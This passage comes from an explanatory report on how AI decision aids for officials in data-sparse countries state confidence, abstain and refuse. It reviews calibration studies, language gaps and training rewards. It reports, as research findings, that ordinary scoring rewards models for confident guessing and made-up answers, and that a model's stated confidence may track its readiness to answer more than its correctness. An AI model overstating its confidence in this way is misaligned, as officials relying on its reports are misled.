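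The method also requires databases that software can query, with clear descriptions of what each series measures. An office that publishes only PDF reports can't offer this, but international databases can partly substitute. Afolabi and colleagues fetched the statistics for their 54 countries automatically from the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys, and a builder could do the same.

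### Where looking it up does not help

Afolabi and colleagues dropped questions for which the databases had no value or an ambiguous one, but officials may still ask them. For example, a query for the poverty rate of a single canton in Togo would have found nothing. The model could then answer from memory or give the region's rate as if it were the canton's. A builder can prevent this by having the aid report the failed query and label any regional figure as regional.

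Other figures are out of date. Before Nigeria released its 2022 survey, an aid could have looked up the poverty rate correctly and still given an answer seven points too low. An aid might be 99% confident that it has quoted a source correctly when there is only an even chance that the figure is still within two points of the truth. If it prints "99% confident", the official will probably think this applies to the current poverty rate. The aid should therefore state what its confidence refers to and give the year of the data.

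Sources can also disagree, as they do on the population of Papua New Guinea. Afolabi and colleagues note that the World Bank's indicators and national survey reports differ on fertility rates, so they used a single source for each indicator. They accepted some variants in grading, but a model may sometimes have lost a point for giving a defensible answer from the other source. The builder of a decision aid also has to choose a default source, but the aid should still show the other figure, because the gap between the two may be the best evidence of uncertainty the official has.

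### Token probability, stated confidence and agreement

When a model answers from memory or has to interpret what it finds, a builder can get a measure of confidence in three ways.

The first is token probability. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Suppose it writes "26.5" as the three tokens "26", "." and "5", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.99 and 0.2. The probability of that exact text is their product, 0.08. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.43. Neither number is the probability that the figure is right. An answer of 26.4 might be just as useful to the official, but it is a different text with its own probability. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

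The builder can get stated confidence without special access by asking the model for the probability that its answer is right. To measure agreement, the builder asks the same question several times and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven of ten answers put a stunting rate at 31%, agreement is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and someone has to decide whether 31% and 31.4% are the same answer.

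Four studies from 2026 measured how well these signals rank right answers above wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used trivia questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studied small open models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested models with and without reasoning, which means working through a problem in writing before answering. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers only reasoning models. The table gives the AUROC for each study in the same order, using Kumaran's results for models without reasoning.

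| Models and questions | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model families, 100 trivia questions | – | 0.94–0.96 | 0.77–0.79 |
| Five open models, four question sets | 0.57 or 0.76 | 0.70 | – |
| Four models without reasoning, two question sets | 0.62–0.80 | 0.51–0.68 | – |
| Reasoning models, six sets of results | – | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.76 |

No signal is best for every model and question set, and stated confidence ranges from almost useless to nearly perfect across them. Token probability has two values in the second row because Kim and Kang measured it twice for the same answers. Its AUROC was 0.57 when they computed it after the bare question and 0.76 when they computed it after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed which signal ranked the answers better. A seller's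 claim that one signal beats another therefore means little unless the seller also gives the exact prompts.

Officials need confidence scores that match how often answers are correct, as well as scores that rank answers by reliability. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested this match, called calibration, in up to 20 open models, using 685,000 long answers to science and arithmetic questions. Agreement across repeated answers was the best-calibrated measure. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and, in models without reasoning, had no meaningful relation to accuracy. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made token probabilities less reliable, because it tends to push nearly all the probability onto one option. Some reasoning models did better on both stated confidence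 and token probabilities.

Checking whether a model repeats its answer will not catch a mistake it makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from the now-old GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question. On 77% of graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller model in the family gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate. Asking another company's model is not a fully independent check either, because Ding found that GPT and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

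This is a particular danger in data-sparse states. A chatbot asked ten times about one district could return the national average every time, or a figure from the only survey that made the news. High agreement among its answers should therefore reassure an official very little, though low agreement is still a useful warning.

Combining a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers may help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.86, better than either signal alone in all six sets of results. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding agreement among three answers, but stated confidence already worked so well on their trivia questions that there was little room for improvement.

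### What a model's "80%" measures

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of being right. In his experiment, published in June 2026, a model answered a question and gave its confidence. In a separate step that the first prompt had not mentioned, it then had to choose between showing its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

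If a model shows its answer whenever its confidence passes some level, its stated confidence will predict that choice very well. Stated confidence would therefore predict the choice better than it predicts correctness, even if it reflected only the evidence for the answer. To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about the same as chance).

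The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about whether an answer is correct. They do this less well in reasoning models, where stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Still, an official may read "80%" as the chance that an answer is right when it may partly reflect how ready the model is to give that answer. If so, a chatbot's decision to answer adds little support to its high stated confidence, because both reflect that readiness.

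### Calibration tests on recent models

The best recent models can state their confidence fairly well. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% every time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

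Five models did worse than honest guessing. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was among the newest. A ministry that picks a small, cheap model can't assume that the model's confidence is as good as that of the same company's large model.

A quarter of these questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Most models stated about 25% confidence on these, as they should when guessing. This is encouraging for questions about figures nobody has collected, but the result may not carry over to them. The kiosk question is obviously unanswerable, whereas a question about stunting in one district looks just like one with a published answer.

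Overconfidence tends to be worst on difficult questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In one set, LifeEval, the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. Models put the probability of being within one year at 34% on average, when it was about 10%. On the easiest versions of the task, they were underconfident. Reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others.

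Forecasts are also a hard case, because nobody can look up the answer. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from a US prediction market, all settled after the models' training data ended. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Nel also reports an expected calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but that figure is doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and the model answered below 50% only once in 300 questions, so it was probably giving its confidence in its own answer instead.

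The newest models recall more facts and make up fewer answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as business, law and health, and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones to give a net score. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Two Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time and otherwise mostly decline to answer.

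None of these tests covers the statistics of a data-sparse state, and Afolabi and colleagues did not record the models' confidence. If the pattern in LifeEval carries over, a chatbot will be most overconfident about countries like Chad, where it gets the fewest figures right. Some evidence suggests that calibration varies between neighbouring countries. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) used models to classify reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, then corrected their probabilities. The correction lowered the Brier score by an average of 17% in Nigeria and 27% in Cameroon, so the original probabilities needed more correction in Cameroon. The language of the question may matter as well. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that when a model had to keep to its English error rate, it could answer only a small share of questions in African languages.

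## When the aid should decline to answer

A chatbot that is often wrong in an official's language could decline to answer the questions it is least sure of, but the official would still have to decide. Likewise, when a map shows "no estimate" for a locality, the relief ministry must send relief or withhold it without one, unless it can find out more in time. Whether declining to answer helps depends on what the ministry does next.

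### When a survey is worth its cost

Suppose a survey would settle whether a locality needs relief. Without it, the ministry picks the cheaper option and pays min(C, pL) on average, where C is the cost of sending relief, L the loss that relief averts and p the probability of need. After a survey it would send relief only if the locality needed it, which costs pC on average. A survey at cost s is worth buying when

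s < min(C, pL) − pC.

In the relief example, C is 20 and L is 100. The right-hand side is 80p when p is below the action threshold of 20%, and 20 − 20p when p is above it. If a survey costs 10, the ministry should survey when the probability of need is between 12.5% and 50%. Below that range need is too unlikely to justify a survey, and above it need is likely enough that the ministry should send relief without one. The right-hand side peaks at 16, at the action threshold, so the ministry should never pay more than 16 to survey one locality.

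Weather forecasters use the same reasoning. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces it to papers by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on rainfall forecasts, gives the cost as min(C, pL) when acting on past frequencies alone and pC with a perfect forecast. The difference is the most that new information could save.

Real surveys can be cheap compared with the aid they direct. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) simulates a cash programme for Ethiopia in which a short survey has a median cost of $13 per household and transfers are $100, both adjusted for local prices. At that ratio, a survey in the relief example would cost 2.6 and would be worth buying at any probability between about 3% and 87%. But money spent on surveys can't go to households, and a model still has to estimate poverty from the answers these short surveys collect.

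An imperfect survey is worth less. Suppose it detects need in 90% of the localities in need and wrongly reports need in 10% of the others. If it costs 10, it is worth buying only when the prior probability of need is between about 16% and 31%.

Delay can remove the benefit of surveying first. At a 30% chance of need, sending relief at once costs 20, while surveying first costs 16 on average. If the wait reduces the share of the loss that relief averts to 80%, that average rises to 22. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, a paper on toxicity tests for chemicals, also includes the cost of delay, because a decision has to wait while a test runs. Results that arrive after floods have closed the road can't help with this season's decision, though the aid's builder can still use them as local labels.

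The rule treats each locality separately, so it undervalues a survey that also provides information about other places. Suppose the 400 remote localities share one rate of need, and the ministry thinks 5% and 40% are equally likely. Sending relief to all of them costs 8,000, and surveying all of them first costs 5,800 on average. Surveying 20 at random instead would almost always show the ministry which rate is right, and would bring the average total cost down to about 5,100.

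An aid should show a well-calibrated probability, since an official who sees 30% can apply the rule herself. It should abstain only when nobody has grounds to trust the number. Even then, a blank can do harm if staff read it as "no need". If the true chance of need is 30%, the ministry would then lose an average of 30 per locality when it could have sent relief for 20.

Showing an unsupported number can also do harm, because people stop admitting what they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, designed questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice alone nearly ended participants' willingness to suspend judgment. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for accuracy and penalising errors reduced the effect but did not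 remove it. So an official who would have phoned the district nurse may not do so once she sees a figure on her screen.

### How much a model could answer in African languages

An aid can abstain on the right questions only if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, published in November 2026, St John Grimbly of the University of Cape Town tested whether open models meet this condition in 16 African languages. The models came from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Aya) and had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test was AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions that professional translators had adapted from an English test. Grimbly put each question to a model four times, with the options in a different order each time, and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

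Across seven models, AUROC averaged 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. To measure the effect on users, Grimbly capped each model's error rate on the African-language questions at its error rate on all the English questions. Each model then answered as many African-language questions as it could within that cap, most confident first. On average, the models could answer only 7.6% of them (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%).

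| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, African languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, African languages | Answered share at English error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% | 31% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 33% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 34% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 33% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 38% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 13% |
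| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 40% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 39% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 7% |

Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. Consider a model that gets 70% of questions right in English and 35% in Hausa, which is close to the averages here. If it ranked all its right answers ahead of its wrong ones, it could answer 50 out of 100 Hausa questions, 35 right and 15 wrong, before its error rate passed 30%. The equivalent ceiling for the seven models was 50.8%, but they answered only 7.6% because they ranked their answers poorly. Random ranking would have given zero. The share of questions answered was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most of the other languages.

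The limit was also lenient, since these models got between 18% and 45% of the English questions wrong. A ministry that could accept only one wrong answer in twenty should expect even fewer answers.

Other measures of confidence were no better. When the models stated their confidence in words, AUROC in the African languages was 0.54, barely above chance. When confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers, the share of questions answered was zero for all three models tested, whether Grimbly sampled 10 answers or 40. Larger models did not close the gap. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

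The reason confidence ranks answers so poorly is less clear. Confidence may be a weaker signal of correctness in African languages, or the questions may be harder for the models in those languages, since confidence ranks answers to hard questions poorly in English too. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap in AUROC almost disappeared. Matching questions by their difficulty in English left between 54% and 91% of the gap. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations either. Under either explanation, the aid answers the same low share of an official's questions.

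Other limits of the study matter more to her. All the questions were translated from English, so questions originally written in an African language could give different results. Grimbly chose each model's confidence cut-off, the level below which it abstains, after seeing which answers were right. A ministry would have to choose one in advance and could do worse. The models are also much smaller than the best commercial ones, which could well answer a larger share of the questions.

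### Why recalibration does not raise the answered share

The models were badly overconfident in the African languages, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.43. Grimbly corrected this for each model and language with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. On questions not used for the fitting, ECE fell to about 0.05, but the share of questions answered stayed at 7.5%.

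Recalibration adjusts confidence along a curve that always rises, so it keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose an assistant states 95% confidence in ten answers, of which six are right, and 85% in another ninety, of which 27 are right. Recalibration makes both figures accurate by lowering the 95% to 60% and the 85% to 30%. But the same ten answers still rank first, and four of them are still wrong. An official who can accept at most 30% errors has no confidence cutoff that gives a usable set of answers, before or after the correction.

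Recalibration does help her see this, because she would have relied on all ten answers if she had taken the original 95% at face value. A builder should therefore correct the confidence before choosing a cut-off, but should not expect the correction to produce more usable answers.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) divides the gap between a real abstaining model and one with perfect ranking into five sources, including noise in the data, a model that is too simple, and wrong ranking. Correcting confidence scores without changing the order of the answers does little to fix wrong ranking. A score that reorders the answers helps, either by using more information about each case or by combining several models. Rewarding a model during training for abstaining may also change the order.

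For a wealth map, the extra information could be a place's distance from the training data or a field report of donated roofs. Correcting each region separately can also change how places in different regions rank against each other. In the earlier base-rate example, the correction moves a remote locality from 10% to 40%, above a documented one at 30%. But the order within the remote region stays the same, so the aid is no better at choosing which remote localities to leave blank.

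### Who gets no answer

Abstention can raise average accuracy while leaving some groups worse off. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had models abstain on their least confident answers in five datasets of photographs, texts and X-rays, and average accuracy rose in all five. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. When the model identified hair colour in photographs of people, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

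This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then give a confident wrong answer for patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet. A confidence cut-off won't remove these errors, just as it wouldn't remove the high wealth estimates for the coastal district with donated roofs.

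Abstention can lower accuracy for a group whose accuracy is already very low, even without such a shortcut. When a question has two possible answers, about half of the answers a model is least sure of tend to be right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers for a group, and 40 are right. If it withholds 20 answers, ten of them right, then 30 of the remaining 80 are right, and accuracy falls from 40% to 37.5%.

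Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the models to be about equally accurate across groups. Training them this way requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. They left open what the downsides of abstention are and whether it is fair for one group to get fewer answers than another.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how the share of requests handled automatically varied by language on three commercial systems, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each system classified 1,000 short requests in each of 51 languages. A request went through automatically if the system's confidence was at least 90%, and otherwise went to a person. OpenAI's system automatically handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. On all three systems, the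 share handled automatically was highest for English.

Many of the answers that the systems sent to a person were correct. When asked the time, OpenAI's system chose the right category in all three languages, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese. Among requests that a system got right in both English and another language, it handled the English version without a person more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. In every language, at most 8.2% of the requests handled without a person were wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) would not have revealed the problem, since it was nearly the same in every language on OpenAI's system.

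These requests were translations from English, which could have favoured English. But the gap was larger when Yao and colleagues used requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages. The systems handled the English translations of these requests 25 to 33 points more often than the originals.

They did not measure what happened to people whose requests went unanswered. In a relief programme, remote localities have fewer labels and less reliable estimates, so a single reliability cut-off would leave them without an estimate most often. If the ministry then works only from the list of localities with estimates, the people it knows least about may get no relief.

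### Protecting places without an estimate

In the relief ministry's support record, 180 of the 400 remote localities have no estimate. The table shows the average total cost of different responses if 40% of the 180 need relief and a survey costs 10.

| What the ministry does in the 180 localities | Average total cost |
|---|---|
| Sends nothing | 7,200 |
| Sends relief to all | 3,600 |
| Surveys all, then sends relief where needed | 3,240 |
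| Surveys all, but so late that relief averts only 80% of the loss | 4,680 |

Sending nothing is the most expensive response here, and it is also what happens if nobody decides what a blank means.

One remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group, for example so that each has an error rate of 5%. The answers are then equally reliable, but some groups still get fewer of them. When Yao and colleagues did this for each language, the share of questions answered was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

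Separate cut-offs also need many local labels. To be 90% sure that an aid's error rate is no higher than 5%, a ministry needs at least 45 answered cases without a single error, because an aid with a 5% error rate would have just under a 10% chance of getting 45 in a row right. If the aid answers only 15% of cases at its strictest cut-off, the ministry must label 300 cases to get 45 answered ones. In the study, 300 labels per language were enough to certify a cut-off in 63% and 55% of trials on two of the systems, compared with about 30% of trials with 150 labels. On OpenAI's system, 500 labels were enough in only 18% of trials. When cut-offs were chosen without such a test, the error rate exceeded the 5% limit in about half of the trials.

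For chatbots, translating the question into English first takes few resources and needs no labels. It reduced the gap in requests handled at the 90% cut-off to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but English still led by 7 to 14 points when every language had to meet the same error rate. Grimbly also found that translation closed about a quarter of the gap in AUROC at equal difficulty. Translation can't help with facts the model never learned, such as most of the Nigerian statistics that models got wrong even in English.

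A protective default is quicker. The ministry decides in advance that a locality without an estimate gets relief unless someone shows that the locality doesn't need it. This makes sense for the ministry because the assumed rate of need among these localities, 40%, is well above its 20% threshold. The roads agency, which acts only above 75%, would choose the opposite default at the same rate. Nobody has measured the rate in these localities, so both defaults depend on a guess, which a ministry should record and replace when it gets a survey.

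The three-way poverty rule of Pettersson and colleagues also limits the share of places in need that it misses, but only on average across the country. If 400 localities need relief and the rule may miss 5% of them, all 20 missed localities could be in the same remote province.

The ministry could also send interviewers to the unmeasured places first. The survey rule alone might not do this, because it favours localities with a probability near 20%, which may be well documented, and travel makes surveys more expensive in remote places. If a visit there costs 25, the rule never recommends one, however little anyone knows about the area. But a few remote surveys also provide information about neighbouring localities and labels for correcting the aid. It therefore makes sense to reserve part of the survey budget for places without estimates and to use the protective default until the results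 arrive.

### What a refusal should contain

When the aid declines to answer, it should explain why, so that the official can choose between these responses. The table gives examples, the first two of which are invented.

| Reason | Best available figure | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Never measured: no survey has covered stunting in this district | 31% for the region, 2021 survey; districts in it probably differ widely | Provincial nutrition office; rapid survey takes six weeks |
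| Measured but not found: a 2024 survey covered the district, but its tables are not in the database | 28% for the district, 2016 survey | Survey unit at the statistics office; reply usually takes two days |
| Sources conflict: Papua New Guinea's population | 10.2 million (2024 census); 11.8 million (model estimate for 2021) | National statistical office |

The official's next step depends on why the aid can't answer. If nobody has measured the rate, she must pay for a survey or use a default. If a survey exists but the aid can't find it, a phone call might be enough to get it, and commissioning another would waste money. If sources conflict, she can plan for both figures or ask the statistics office which one suits her purpose.

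A chatbot answering from memory cannot reliably distinguish a figure that doesn't exist from one missing from its training data. To explain why a figure is unavailable, the aid needs a catalogue of which surveys covered which places and years. Without that catalogue, it should print "not found" and list the sources it searched, because "no data exist" could stop the official from looking further.

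When the aid withholds an answer, the fallback figure should come from a different source. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using only photographs on which a model had abstained. People did best when they knew that the model had abstained but did not see its prediction. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant its predictions could only mislead. An aid's rejected answers may be somewhat more accurate, but an official will find it hard to ignore a number that the aid has just marked as unreliable.

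When the aid declines to answer, it should state the fallback figure's area and year and explain what the figure implies for the decision. For example, if the regional rate of need is 25%, the ministry would send relief based on that figure alone, but a locality only slightly better off than the regional average would fall below the threshold for relief.

When the aid names a person or office who can find out the answer, the referral is most useful if it includes what finding out would cost and when the answer would arrive. The official can then use the cost in the survey rule and check whether the answer would come before she has to decide.

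There is little evidence on how officials react to refusals. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group always got advice. The other group knew that the AI would sometimes abstain, and on two of the decisions saw only the message "No advice available". Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, 53% of those who had seen refusals later accepted advice, compared with 38% of those who had not. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

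Senior officials who trust their own judgment may therefore pay more attention to an aid that sometimes abstains. In the experiment, the aid refused to advise on randomly chosen decisions and gave no reason, so the results can't show whether an explanation would have made people more willing to accept later advice.

The builder should store each refusal with its reason, region and language. The ministry can use these records to calculate the share of questions answered for each group, as Yao and colleagues recommend for languages, and to see which missing figures its staff ask for most often.

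## Training a model to state its confidence truthfully

Recalibrating a finished model doesn't change how its answers rank by confidence, but further training can. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The confidence a model learns to state therefore depends on how the software computes the score.

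### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

A model usually scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If it has a 10% chance of guessing a district's stunting rate correctly, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing never scores worse than "I don't know", however unlikely the guess is to be right. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so the model loses no points for claiming 99% confidence in its guess.

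Public tests give developers the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but may still rate it below an answer with factual errors. A developer who picks models by accuracy will tend to pick the ones that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

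Some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text. The 2026 paper proves a rough lower limit on errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model with only this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A stunting rate printed once in a PDF report is a similar fact, although the rates of neighbouring districts give a model some basis for an estimate. Changing the score can teach the model to abstain or to state low confidence, but it won't supply the missing figure.

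### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a different score: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold written into the question. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering. With a 70% chance it loses 0.2, so it does better to abstain. At t = 0 the penalty disappears and the scheme is ordinary grading again.

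The threshold, t, should depend on how much the official stands to lose from a wrong answer and gain from a right one. If a wrong budget figure does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, t is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold because users need different ones, and no imperfect model can be best for all of them without being told which applies.

Their 2026 paper tested this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models that were then among the strongest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher. The paper also shows that focusing on accuracy can hide an improvement. When GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent, its accuracy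 fell from 49% to 42%, but its share of wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%.

*TIAR* (2026) points out that several training methods use a fixed penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. It proposes a reward for abstaining that runs from +1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on questions it always gets right. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on the former and answer the latter, but the break-even point is still 50%. A ministry that needs a 90% threshold would have to ask for a larger penalty.

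### A reward for truthful confidence

Abstention training teaches a model to judge whether an answer's chance of being right is above or below one threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to state the probability itself. The model gets the usual score of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that score and its stated confidence. The table shows the reward when an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

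| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A model that states confidence q in an answer with probability p of being right scores p² − (q − p)² on average. For any given p, this average is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. This score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster maximises its average score only by stating the probability it holds. Because the first term grows with p, the model also scores higher by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

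This reward is closely related to the penalty scheme. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a stated confidence of 60% as a decision to answer under every threshold below 60% and to abstain under every higher one. Averaging the answer's scores across all thresholds, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on threshold t, gives exactly the squared-error reward. A builder can therefore train the model once and let each official apply her own threshold.

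### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues tested their calibration reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs of text. They kept both paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest. For comparison, they trained a second copy with the ordinary right-or-wrong score. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE), and gives accuracy for the copy trained with the calibration reward.

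| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary score | ECE, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training, all paragraphs present | 62% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same type, some needed paragraphs removed | 44% | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Trivia (unfamiliar) | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Obscure facts from SimpleQA (unfamiliar) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Common sense (unfamiliar) | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Average of six unfamiliar sets | 56% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

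The calibration reward lowered accuracy by about one point on the first set, but the model's confidence became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC, which measures this ranking, rose from 0.50 to 0.69 on the first set and from 0.50 to 0.68 on average across the unfamiliar sets.

The results are good in the row with missing paragraphs, which resembles an assistant whose documents don't contain the figure an official wants. Chad's statistics are more like the obscure facts, where the trained model was still far too confident. On common-sense questions it was mostly underconfident. Perhaps its confidence stayed too close to its usual accuracy in training, which would make it too high on harder questions and too low on easier ones.

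The results also depended on the training questions and the model. Training on mathematics instead gave an ECE of 0.54 on the obscure facts. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the calibration reward lowered ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23 on the familiar type of question, although average ECE on unfamiliar sets fell from 0.29 to 0.17.

Asking a model to reason about its uncertainty takes fewer resources but reduced calibration error much less. When the ordinary model had to write out this reasoning before stating its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar sets fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. Training for abstention, with half a point for "I don't know", gave an ECE of 0.35.

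A buyer who can't retrain a commercial model could train a second model to judge its answers. In the same experiments, one such judge had an ECE of 0.07 on the familiar type of question and 0.24 on the unfamiliar sets, nearly as good as training with the calibration reward. Another version had an ECE of 0.06 on obscure facts but 0.42 on common-sense questions. It probably did well on obscure facts because it had low confidence in nearly everything unfamiliar, so a seller could make it look well calibrated by testing it on those questions.

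Later work has mostly refined this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence during its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that when a model chooses among fixed options and the developer knows the right one, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less noise. Neither change addresses the gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions.

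A model can also be trained to state its confidence in words instead of numbers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes one such method, R-Tuning. The developer records which training questions the model answers correctly, then trains it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. These two phrases can't distinguish a 55% chance of being right from a 95% chance. A developer could assign a probability to each of several phrases and apply the squared-error reward to that probability, but for officials' questions this is only a proposal.

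### Right on average, wrong for Chad

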